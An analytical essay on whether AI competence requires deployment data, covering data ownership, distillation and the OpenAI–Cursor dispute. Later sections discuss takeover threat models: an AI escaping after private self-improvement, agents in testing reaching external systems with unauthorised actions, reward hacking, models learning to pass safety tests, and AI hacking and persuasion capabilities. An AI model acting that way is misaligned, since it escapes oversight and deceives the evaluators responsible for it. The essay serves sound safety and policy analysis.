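The usable share is probably the most uncertain input. A record is usable only if the firm lets the developer keep it and someone eventually finds out whether the work was good. Better software for recording work and checking results could therefore speed up the loop as much as a large increase in adoption. Adoption would probably also grow as models improved. If the amount of usable data doubled every year, the original example would reach 300 work-years after two years instead of three.

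Small occupations produce data slowly even when their records are good. An occupation with 5,000 workers and half of its records usable would still take six years to reach 300 work-years. A developer could hire 1,000 of those workers and record them for four months, but that would be a fifth of the occupation. For such jobs, AI would have to rely on transfer from related work or on learning from much less data.

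How efficiently the AI learns matters more than any of these percentages. In the original example, an AI that could learn the job from three years of experience, as a person might, would have enough data in about 11 days, while one that needed 30,000 years of experience would need three centuries to get enough. Davidson's sequence is therefore plausible if the research loop produces a human-like learner, because even modest deployment would then provide enough data for most large occupations. Without such a learner, progress in each job would depend heavily on how many firms adopted AI and what data they agreed to share.

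The example also assumes that one developer collects all the data. If three developers each served a third of the firms and kept their records to themselves, each would need nine years to collect what a single developer serving every firm could collect in three.

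## Who holds the data, and whether capability concentrates

In the invented occupation of 100,000 workers, splitting the records among three developers tripled the time each needed to learn the job. A developer that got most of the records could therefore learn it well before its competitors. This depends on who controls records of work and whether competitors can learn the same things without them.

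### How records of work reach developers

When a self-employed bookkeeper pastes an invoice into a chatbot, the developer can often train on the conversation unless she has opted out. OpenAI has let ChatGPT users opt out since April 2023. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its free and individual paid plans whether it could train on their chats, and said that if they agreed it would keep the chats for up to five years. Such conversations are plentiful, but they rarely show how the work turned out. If an auditor corrects the model's suggested entry nine months later, the developer doesn't see the correction.

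Companies get different terms from consumers. Since March 2023, OpenAI's policy has been not to train on data sent through its API, which lets other firms' software use its models, unless the customer opts in. Anthropic left its business products out of the 2025 change, and Google has made a similar promise to companies that use Gemini in its office software. In his September 2026 Forethought essay, Davidson described "we will never train on your data" as the winning sales pitch to businesses. A developer therefore cannot train on most of the accounting work its model does for a firm, except where an employee pastes company records into a personal account.

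A firm may not be free to share all its records, which include suppliers' bank details and employees' pay. Under European data protection law, it needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and the basis for using an employee's data to run payroll does not automatically cover training an AI. American law protects a trade secret only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a firm that handed over its methods without conditions could lose that protection. Neither rule bans training. Davidson lists legal limits on customer data as a possible cause of delay but doubts they would matter much.

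In most cases, the employer owns recordings of employees at work and so decides whether to sell them. In Germany, a company whose employees have elected a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. New York State requires private employers to give staff written notice of electronic monitoring but does not require consent. Davidson's plan to record 1,000 people in each occupation would therefore probably be easier to carry out in New York than in Germany.

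Developers can bypass employers by paying experts to produce examples of their work. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, described Project Mercury, in which more than 100 former investment bankers built financial models for OpenAI at $150 an hour. Applicants had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, then a test on financial statements and another on modelling. About once a week, each contractor wrote a prompt in simple terms and built the matching Excel model for a deal such as a restructuring or a stock-market listing. They had to follow the industry's formatting conventions, including margin widths and italicised percentages. A reviewer sent back corrections before the work went into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told Bloomberg that outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay its experts.

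A hundred people working at that pace would produce about 5,000 models a year. At ten hours each, the models would cost $1,500 apiece, or $7.5 million in total, about 1.5% of the $500 million that OpenAI expected to spend on training data in 2026. The banks that trained these people got none of the money. Firms control their records much better than their know-how, because a bank can usually stop a departing employee from taking client files but not from using her general skill. But the contractors' models are of invented deals, so none shows how a real client reacted to a low valuation.

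Software makers hold another large store of information about work. Barber and Denain point out that they are natural partners for building environments because they know how their products behave and where users get stuck. Anthropic has worked with Benchling, whose software biologists use, and OpenAI with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Outsiders don't know what data these partners share. Other companies refuse access. Amazon sued Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked most AI agents from its site.

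Google needs no partner to get data on office work because it owns Docs, Sheets and Slides, and its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Kourabi and Patel expected Google to train Gemini on this behaviour eventually, and thought internal politics would be a bigger obstacle than technology. They also said Google had made its products harder to scrape so that other companies would have more trouble building copies to train on. But promises to business customers limit how Google can use its data, and watching someone edit a spreadsheet doesn't reveal whether the numbers were right.

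### When more users make a better product

The usual argument for concentration is that the developer with the most users gets the most feedback, improves its product fastest and so wins still more users. Economists call this a data network effect, meaning that data from each user makes the product more useful to the others. Hagiu and Wright describe this loop in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* and argue that people usually overestimate the advantage it gives.

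Learning from a customer may help only that customer. *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models competition between firms that learn across users, by pooling different customers' data, and within users, by learning from one customer's repeated use. An assistant that gets better at handling late supplier bills for every customer because 500 of them corrected it has learned across users. If it learns only that one customer's cleaning company bills late, it becomes harder for that customer to replace but no more attractive to others. Within-user learning therefore helps a developer keep existing customers more than it helps attract new ones.

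Promises not to train on business data mostly rule out using what a model learns from one business customer to improve it for other users. A developer can keep notes for each client, but under such a contract it can't put what it learns from them into a shared model. So the loop should be strongest in consumer products and in coding tools whose users allow training.

The shape of the learning curve matters as well. Suppose an assistant's error rate on ledger entries is 1/√n, where n is the number of monthly closes in its training data, and the leading developer always has four times as many as its rival:

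| Closes held by the rival | Closes held by the leader | Rival's errors per 10,000 entries | Leader's errors per 10,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 million | 4 million | 10 | 5 |
| 100 million | 400 million | 1 | 0.5 |

The curve is invented, but learning from data often slows in roughly this way. The leader always makes half as many errors, but its advantage shrinks from 50 errors to half an error. A firm whose accountant checks every entry would hardly notice that half an error, while a firm that wanted to stop checking altogether might still pay to avoid it. Diminishing returns therefore weaken the loop most where a person still checks the work.

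Data also goes out of date. If tax rules change every January, closes from five years ago give the leader little advantage, and a newcomer has to match only the recent ones. The leader still collects more new closes each year than the newcomer, as long as it keeps its customers.

Customers' expectations, which Hagiu and Wright include in their model, can work in the leader's favour. If finance directors expect one developer to have the best assistant next year, they may sign with it now and supply the data that makes its assistant the best. Even so, Hagiu and Wright say in *Data-enabled learning* that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in. An accounting assistant can close the books even if few others use it, whereas a messaging app is useless to someone whose friends all use another.

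The best public evidence from AI fits this view. Cursor reported gains of only around 2–3% from training its coding agent on live use, so a company starting with another company's good model would not be far behind at first.

Hagiu and Wright warn that forcing a leader to share its data can unintentionally leave customers worse off, and so can privacy restrictions. For example, a developer that offers a cheap assistant to collect data has less reason to keep it cheap if rivals get the data too.

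### Buying exclusivity, or buying the industry

A rich developer can also pay to keep tasks from its rivals. An exclusive task costs four to five times as much as a shared one. A vendor would earn the same amount by selling a shared task to four or five laboratories, so the higher price may just make up for lost sales.

This makes exclusivity expensive even for the largest buyers. If a shared task costs $600, $100 million buys about 167,000 shared tasks but only 33,000 to 42,000 exclusive ones. A laboratory that bought only exclusive tasks would get about as many as a rival that bought shared ones with a fifth of the budget. The laboratory could instead pay for exclusivity only on the few thousand tasks that are hardest to reproduce, but the rival could then hire other experts to write similar ones, unless the field has very few experts.

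Anthropic and OpenAI have bought environments in different ways. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that Anthropic was often the first customer of new companies that build environments, gave them exclusive contracts and sometimes taught them how to build. They thought Anthropic wanted many vendors to compete so that prices would fall. If that works, its competitors should pay less too. OpenAI used fewer vendors but spent more overall, and was building its own team of experts to avoid paying the vendors' margins.

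A vendor that sells without exclusivity can supply the same tasks to several laboratories. Kourabi and Patel believed that Surge, one of the largest suppliers, sold to the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and Z.ai as well as to American ones, and that this access explained much of the improvement in Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They gave no direct evidence, but the claim is plausible because both models had improved at the kinds of office work that such vendors cover. Free collections exist too. Prime Intellect, an AI company, runs a public Environments Hub, and the Institute of Foundation Models released the pipelines that produced its K2-Horizon tasks.

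A developer that can't buy the data it wants could enter an industry and produce the data itself. Reed thinks AI companies may take over industries one at a time, because if useful feedback comes only from deployment, "the winning move is to just become the deployer". A developer that owned an accounting firm could follow an entry from January to the audit without negotiating with an outside company. The firm would still owe its clients confidentiality, and its records would cover only the kinds of companies that hired it.

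The nearest example so far is in coding. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was buying Cursor, and that the two companies had been training a model together for months. The purchase gave SpaceX a popular product and an experienced team as well as ongoing feedback from programmers, so the $60 billion price doesn't show how much the data was worth. A developer could not afford to buy companies in many industries at anything like that price. A regional accounting firm would cost far less but also supply far less data.

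### Scale AI after Meta's investment

Meta's investment in Scale AI tests whether buying a supplier gives a developer control of the supply. Scale was one of the largest sellers of training data, and all the leading laboratories were customers. Its 2024 revenue was above $1.4 billion, according to Kourabi and Patel. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new AI group.

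Several laboratories then mostly stopped buying from Scale, because they didn't want Meta to learn which data they were asking for. A competitor that sees an order for 2,000 tasks on hospital billing learns what the laboratory's model is bad at and what the laboratory plans to sell next. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave the same concern as a reason for building environments in-house.

The departing customers found other suppliers quickly. Surge and Mercor grew, and Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 new companies selling environments. Meta got some of Scale's leaders and its evaluation staff, but it didn't get the other laboratories' future orders, and the experts who write tasks could work for anyone. The case is good evidence that a developer will struggle to monopolise expert labour by buying the company that organises it. It is weaker evidence about data that only one firm has,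 such as a hospital's patient histories, because customers couldn't get that data from another supplier.

### Training on a rival's outputs

A competitor can also copy what a leading model has learned, which is called distillation. For example, it could write thousands of accounting tasks, send them to the leading model through its API, keep the answers that pass a check, and train its own model to imitate them. A banker's demonstration of a task might cost $1,500. If a leading model can already do the work, an attempt of 500,000 tokens costs about $7.50 at the $15 per million output tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4.

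The method works at least for the tasks that a developer copies. In Microsoft's Echoverse experiment, a small model trained to imitate GPT-5.4 improved a lot in simulated applications but only slightly on live websites.

In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that lagging AI labs stay so close to the leaders by copying them. If progress came mainly from training tricks and network design, he reasons, catching up would be hard, because a model's answers don't reveal them. He says the answers do reveal training data, so rivals can extract it. He cites Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

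That estimate is evidence against the strongest claims of concentration. If user feedback already gave the leaders an unmatchable advantage, developers without so many customers should be further behind. But the estimate doesn't establish Patel's explanation. Researchers change employers and publish papers, vendors sell the same tasks to several laboratories, and computing gets cheaper. Any of these would help followers catch up even if nobody copied any answers.

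The four-month figure also measures something narrower than the ability to do jobs, because public benchmarks contain a lot of mathematics and coding, where data is easy to get, and little work that depends on private records. An open model might be four months behind on a coding test and three years behind at handling insurance claims. Outsiders can compare only the models they can use, so the figure would not include the lead of a laboratory that kept its best model for its own research, and rivals could not copy that model. A fixed lag also means more when progress is fast. If AI began to improve three times as quickly, a follower four months behind would lack advances that now take a year to develop.

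Companies could also be close on average but far apart in particular fields. A commenter on Will DePue's essay about data notes that Anthropic concentrated earlier and harder on coding, and OpenAI on mathematics, and that such a head start can be difficult to overcome. The commenter doesn't expect the two to diverge much, since both care about both fields. Kourabi and Patel think the divergence could be larger in science, where each laboratory chooses its own expensive experiments. Capability could then be spread among several companies, with a different one leading in each field.

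### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor lets programmers choose among models from several developers. After SpaceX bought it, OpenAI's outputs were passing through a competitor's product. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would give it no new models in the meantime. Its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It accuses Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought it, and says Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Those terms forbid customers from using the outputs of OpenAI's models to develop competing models.

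OpenAI then changed its mind, extending access when the deadline arrived and announcing a new agreement on 2 December that kept its models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how the models and their outputs are used, and improvements to OpenAI's own safeguards. *오픈AI, 8월 통보한 그록 빌드 차단 철회…GPT-6 아스트라·솔 6.2 계속 쓴다* (송, 2026) reports that stronger defences against distillation were a condition of the deal, and that the success rate of attempts to extract a model's reasoning had fallen from 54.0% to 0.2%. That reasoning is especially useful to a copier because it shows the steps between a question and its answer. Every paying customer can still see the final answers, so such defences make copying less effective but don't end it.

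Neither company has explained the reversal. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. If the first guess is right, the need for customers limits how far a leading developer will go to protect itself from copying. The episode also showed how much a product can depend on its model supplier. Cursor got eleven weeks' notice after working with OpenAI for nearly four years.

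OpenAI and Cursor haven't published the terms that would matter most for concentration, which are those covering who gets the data from programmers' corrections. When a programmer using Cursor rejects a suggestion from an OpenAI model and rewrites it, the correction is valuable to both companies as training data. Cursor is better placed to record it because it can see whether the new code is still there a week later.

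### Davidson's two deals

Davidson thinks firms might refuse to share their data. If a firm's advantage comes from its records, an AI trained on them could be sold to competitors and give them the same advantage. He proposes two deals that might persuade firms to share.

In the first, the developer buys the data outright. Davidson argues that an AI trained on the records of one firm, and perhaps of similar ones, could create far more value across the economy than the firm could earn alone. The developer could therefore pay well above the firm's expected future profits, for instance in its own shares, and still gain. He thinks such sales are rare today because AI can't yet get enough value from the data.

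He says this might fail because some chief executives would rather run their companies than sell what makes them special, and others might hold out for a larger share of the gains. Holding out is a more serious problem if the developer needs every seller. Suppose ten firms each expect $100 million in future profits, and an AI trained on all their records would be worth $2 billion. The developer could pay each firm $100 million and have $1 billion left. If it needs every firm, the last one to sign can demand nearly all of that $1 billion, so each has a reason to wait. If the records of any five would be enough, a firm that waits may be left out.

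Once the AI has learned the trade from five firms, the other five lose much of their advantage and are paid nothing, so being left out could be worse than selling. Each firm might accept less than $100 million for fear that the others will sell first. Where firms have much the same know-how, data sales therefore seem more likely than Davidson's argument requires, but prices could be much lower than he suggests. Reed argues that data-holders have far more power than they realise and should use it. That seems right for a firm with unique records or a group of firms that negotiate together, but probably not for ten similar accounting firms acting alone.

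Under the second deal, the developer fine-tunes a model on the firm's records for that firm's exclusive use, so the firm keeps its advantage. Davidson finds this more convincing than an outright sale, though he accepts that models would learn more slowly than if firms pooled their data. He also notes that the firm may not trust the developer to keep its word, employees may resist training their replacements, the law may delay the use of customer data, and companies may be slow to adopt new technology. He expects competition to overcome most of these obstacles, because once one firm in an industry has such a system, its rivals will find it hard to refuse one.

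A market for custom training already exists. Kourabi and Patel describe startups that train open models, often Alibaba's Qwen, on a single client's tasks for about a fifth of what OpenAI would charge. They thought OpenAI's service was unstable and too expensive for most customers, but that the large laboratories would eventually take most of the revenue by working directly with clients who can spend millions. An open model also requires less trust, because the client can keep the trained weights on its own machines. But the starting model is weaker, about four months behind the best ones if Epoch AI's figure applies to the client's kind of work.

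A more basic limit on exclusive training is that one accounts department closes its books only twelve times a year. Today's models would learn very little from a dozen closes, so the developer with the most pooled data would have a much better product to offer. If models could learn from a dozen examples, as a new employee does, a firm could keep its records to itself and lose little. The size of a developer's data collection would then matter much less, but the first developer to build such a model would have a large advantage until others learned how to copy it.

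## How much warning deployment-bound progress would give

A company that needs feedback from thousands of workplaces would find it hard to build a very dangerous AI system in secret. This is the basis of a hopeful argument about how much warning the world would get:

1. To do catastrophic harm, such as taking control of a country, an AI system would need broad competence in the real world.
2. It can get that competence only by working there.
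3. Firms adopt AI gradually and in public view.
4. People will therefore see weaker systems fail first, and will have time to respond before stronger ones arrive.

Reed lists winning a knife fight and negotiating with the Houthis among the skills that have no equivalent of GitHub, and adds that "this fact may save us all." He imagines a system with harmful goals that improves itself in a data centre for a year and then breaks out. He expects it to do as badly as his own plans do in the board game *Twilight Imperium*.

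Reed concludes that AI policy's growing focus on "internal deployment", meaning the use of AI inside the laboratory that built it, "may well be misplaced". He says the same of the focus on automated AI research. Companies' safety frameworks once focused on models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, but in 2024 and 2025 attention moved to automated AI research as the main route to losing control. Reed still expects superintelligence and doubts that the world will look normal in 50 years, but he expects superintelligence to come from use by customers, more slowly and more visibly.

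### Hacking

The first step of the argument applies only to some dangers. An AI system that could find flaws in software but couldn't run a shop might still do great harm if a criminal gang supplied everything else.

The second step also fails for hacking. An attack on a copy of a program either works or doesn't, so software can score it, and a laboratory can reset the copy and try again. The laboratory can also use the same browser that everyone else uses, which removes much of the fidelity gap.

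The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures hacking tasks by how long they would take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than expected even from the faster trend.

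AISI also tests models on longer attacks against two simulated company networks. A late version of Mythos Preview completed the first attack, which has 32 steps, in 6 of 10 attempts, and the second in 3 of 10. An earlier version had never completed the second, and neither had any other model, so an important ability can appear between two versions of one model. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' tasks, according to an AISI report covered in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. But the simulated networks had no defenders, and each attempt started with the attacker already inside. AISI says the results don't show how models would do against well-defended systems.

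OpenAI found a higher level of skill in GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had. Astra was the first model the company had put at that level. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

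The evidence came from benchmarks and experts' tests. Astra got a perfect score on one benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed security flaws. Reed's objection that a laboratory can't check its own progress is weak when applied to hacking, because people keep finding new flaws to test models on.

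OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives Astra's release date as 3 September, so the public had 27 days' notice. The company had first treated a model as "High", the level below, only in February. The August notice came from OpenAI's decision to publish its test results and did not depend on anyone first seeing a weaker system fail in a workplace.

Deployment may still have helped produce the skill, since programmers had used OpenAI's earlier models for years. Reed also exempts coding from his argument, so he could accept all of this. But his exemption then includes a skill that matters much more for safety than its share of the economy suggests.

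A model can also cause trouble outside the laboratory before it goes on sale. In 2026, AI agents still in testing or training reached external computer systems. OpenAI now says that models may take unauthorised actions during internal development as well as after public deployment, and it paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. This risk is a good reason to keep rules on internal use even if Reed is right about most other skills. A regulator who watched only products on the market would have learned of Astra's abilities on the day of its release, unless OpenAI had chosen to announce them earlier.

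### Persuasion

Reed's argument should apply better to skills that involve people, because a laboratory has no voters or donors to practise on. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested one of these skills, persuasion, in four experiments with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first three, participants discussed a British policy question by text with a human or an AI, and rated their agreement before and after. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

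Professional canvassers, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, moved people's views 6.9 points more than the control chat did on a 100-point scale. AI models moved views 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. The models also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than the control group, and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21p more.

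These were general-purpose models following written instructions, and none had worked as a canvasser. Most of their advantage seems to come from writing more text, faster, which a model can learn to do without a job in fundraising. In the debaters' experiment, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

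A laboratory that wanted a more persuasive model could also buy the practice conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much each reply would change a person's mind. That is more conversations than five canvassers would have in their careers. The study found that training for persuasion could make models substantially more persuasive, and it didn't require any employer's cooperation.

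However, the people in the 2026 experiments were strangers in a paid study with little at stake. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Hackenburg and colleagues also say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so the models may have benefited from a lot of public deployment, though not in workplaces. A model can apparently learn without on-the-job experience how to persuade a stranger in a quarter of an hour. Holding a political coalition together for a year is much harder, and these experiments didn't test anything like it.

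### What the public gets to see

Even after a model is released, most people may see only part of what it can do. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could stop legitimate tasks by mistake, including some unrelated to security. These limits are sensible, but they make ordinary use a poor guide to the model's full abilities. Many failures at work also stay private, because a firm whose accounting agent has paid a fraudulent invoice has little reason to disclose it.

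In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected "lots of heads up" before AI systems could learn on the job as people do. He argued that laboratories have an incentive to release new methods quickly, so the public will see a broken early version first. The memory features of 2026 fit this prediction fairly well. But the prediction depends on laboratories continuing to release new methods quickly, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. If laboratories hold back their most dangerous systems, the public will see fewer early failures, and how much warning it gets will depend on what the laboratories choose to report.

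### How fast the warning could run out

The amount of warning also depends on how quickly a skill grows. Suppose people first worry about a skill when AI can do tasks of a certain length, and it becomes dangerous when AI can do tasks 16 times as long. Sixteen is four doublings, so:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(16) = doubling time × 4

This gives 32 months of warning at AISI's November 2025 estimate of 8 months per doubling, and about 19 months at its February 2026 estimate of 4.7. The factor of 16 is invented, but the newer estimate cuts the warning by about 40% whatever the factor.

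Learning on the job could shorten the warning much further. Patel expects a "huge discontinuity" in the value of AI models once they can learn at work, because copies of a model could pool what they learn. If that reduced the doubling time to one month, the 32 months would become four. Deployment would still be public but no longer gradual. Such a fast rise seems unlikely with today's methods, because the copies' lessons can conflict and firms keep information secret, though a much more efficient learner would have less trouble with both.

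Shared learning could also spread bad behaviour. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 online essay, describes how copies of a model could pass goals and values to each other through shared memory or shared training. If all the copies change together, the same fault could appear in thousands of firms in the same week, whereas the hopeful argument assumes that one careless firm will have an accident from which everyone else can learn.

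### Safety tests that go out of date

Most models on the market have fixed weights, so a safety test from before release still describes the model months later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant to show what could happen if the weights kept changing. The assistant passes its safety tests and is released. Security researchers use it for legitimate research, and it gradually becomes better at attacks. Other users complain when it refuses their requests, usually with good reason, so it learns to refuse less. After six months it is more dangerous than the model that passed the tests, although nobody attacked it.

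Safety training currently comes near the end of a model's training, so the model learns little afterwards that could weaken it. A model that learns on the job would keep learning throughout its deployment, and any of that learning could weaken the safety training.

In January 2026, the initiative thought that learning of this kind was still far off for the leading general models. But Cursor already retrains its coding agent about every five hours. At that pace, a thorough two-week safety evaluation would be about 67 versions out of date when it finished.

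Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe the problem more formally. The probability that a system gives the output y is:

p(y | z, x)

Here x is the input and z is the system's internal state, which includes its weights, its stored notes and the current conversation. In a frozen system z never changes, but in a learning system it depends on the system's whole history, so two copies of one accounting assistant may answer the same question differently after a year at different firms. These changes can be hard to predict. For example, one developer rewarded a model for having a "Nerdy" personality, and the model started to mention goblins more often.

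Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the whole course of a system's learning. For the accounting assistant, evaluators would simulate months of work and corrections at many different firms. At regular intervals they would pause the learning and test the assistant's abilities and its willingness to do harmful things. They would use the results to train a monitor to predict, from a real assistant's recent experience, whether it was likely to develop problems.

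Such forecasts might fail because small differences can grow quickly, as they do in long-range weather forecasts. If a small difference between two copies doubled every week, measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only about ten weeks (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). A system might also settle into one of several lasting patterns of behaviour, and the simulations might reach only the harmless ones. One bad result would show that a system can go wrong, but good results, however many, wouldn't rule it out. The simulated firms also wouldn't match real ones exactly. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest limiting how much a system can learn before its next check, and stopping or reversing the learning when forecasts become unreliable, though developers would be free to ignore this advice.

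Undoing harmful learning may be harder than noticing it. Suppose a finance director tells the assistant to pay one bill without a receipt. The assistant saves a note, later turns it into a general rule, and then builds the rule into its routine for paying suppliers. Deleting the note would leave the routine in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairs that reach everything derived from a bad lesson, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again. It also cites work in which experience from harmless tasks made agents less safe.

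Written notes at least let people see what an agent has learned. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports problems such as reward hacking in agents that learn through written memories, but points out that people can read those memories and intervene. Nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad lesson from a model's weights. In his reply to Patel's essay, Greenblatt thought that better on-the-job learning might come from models that keep their working notes as internal numbers instead of words, and warned that this would greatly increase the risk of harmful goals. The methods that most improve on-the-job learning may therefore make it hardest to see what a model has learned.

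The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that regulators could require logs of what a model has learned, continuous certification, and a new evaluation whenever a model differs too much from the version they tested. For the last rule, regulators would have to measure changes in behaviour as well as the size of the change to the model, because a tiny edit can have a large effect, as it did when GPT-6 Astra repaired a small model. Frequent testing also carries a risk, because a model that learns from everything may learn to pass the tests.

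### Taking control and keeping it

Defenders of the hopeful argument can reply that breaking into computers is very different from holding power for years. To stay in control, an AI system would have to run large organisations, keep human allies, win conflicts, and maintain power stations and chip factories. It couldn't rehearse much of this in private. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough data to begin would take months, and the first attempt to learn from it would fail.

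This reply is convincing about a system that has never dealt with the outside world and tries to take over in a week. It is less reassuring if people help, because a government or criminal group with a private hacking system already has managers, buildings and, in some cases, soldiers. A system that learned as efficiently as a person could also pick up the missing skills after escaping. Reed and Davidson's disagreement about whether an isolated laboratory could develop such a learner therefore matters for safety as well as for the economy. An attack on hospitals or power grids could also kill many people even if the attacker gained no lasting control.

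Reed's argument is therefore a better reason to add monitoring of deployment than to stop monitoring internal use. Laboratories can make progress in hacking and AI research privately, so governments need to know about models before release. For skills that depend on customers' work, reports of accidents at those customers would be more useful, but few firms will publish them voluntarily.

### Signals to watch

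Several measurements could show which view is closer to the truth:

| What to measure | If broad competence needs deployment | If laboratories can develop it privately |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between laboratory scores and results in real jobs | Stays wide until models have done the job | Is already small at release |
| Skill in jobs where few firms use AI | Falls further behind | Rises with other skills |
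| Improvement between versions without new customer data | Small outside coding and mathematics | Large in many fields |
| Where dangerous skills first appear | In customers' accident reports | In tests before release |

On the last measure, Astra's hacking ability supports the laboratory view, but only for one skill. On the first measure, which is probably the most useful, Microsoft's Echoverse experiment is weak evidence against that view, because its small agent improved far more in simulation than on live websites. AISI plans to add active defenders to its simulated networks, which will make them a better guide to real attacks.

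For most office jobs, we lack data on how often agents finish real work that nobody later has to correct. Developers and their customers could publish this rate for each occupation, next to the model's score on simulated versions of the same job. It would also help to know whether the different kinds of learning after deployment will arrive before or after other milestones in AI capability, a question from the 2026 research agenda *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*. If models could already learn a new job in days when first deployed, the early failures that the hopeful argument relies on might last only weeks.
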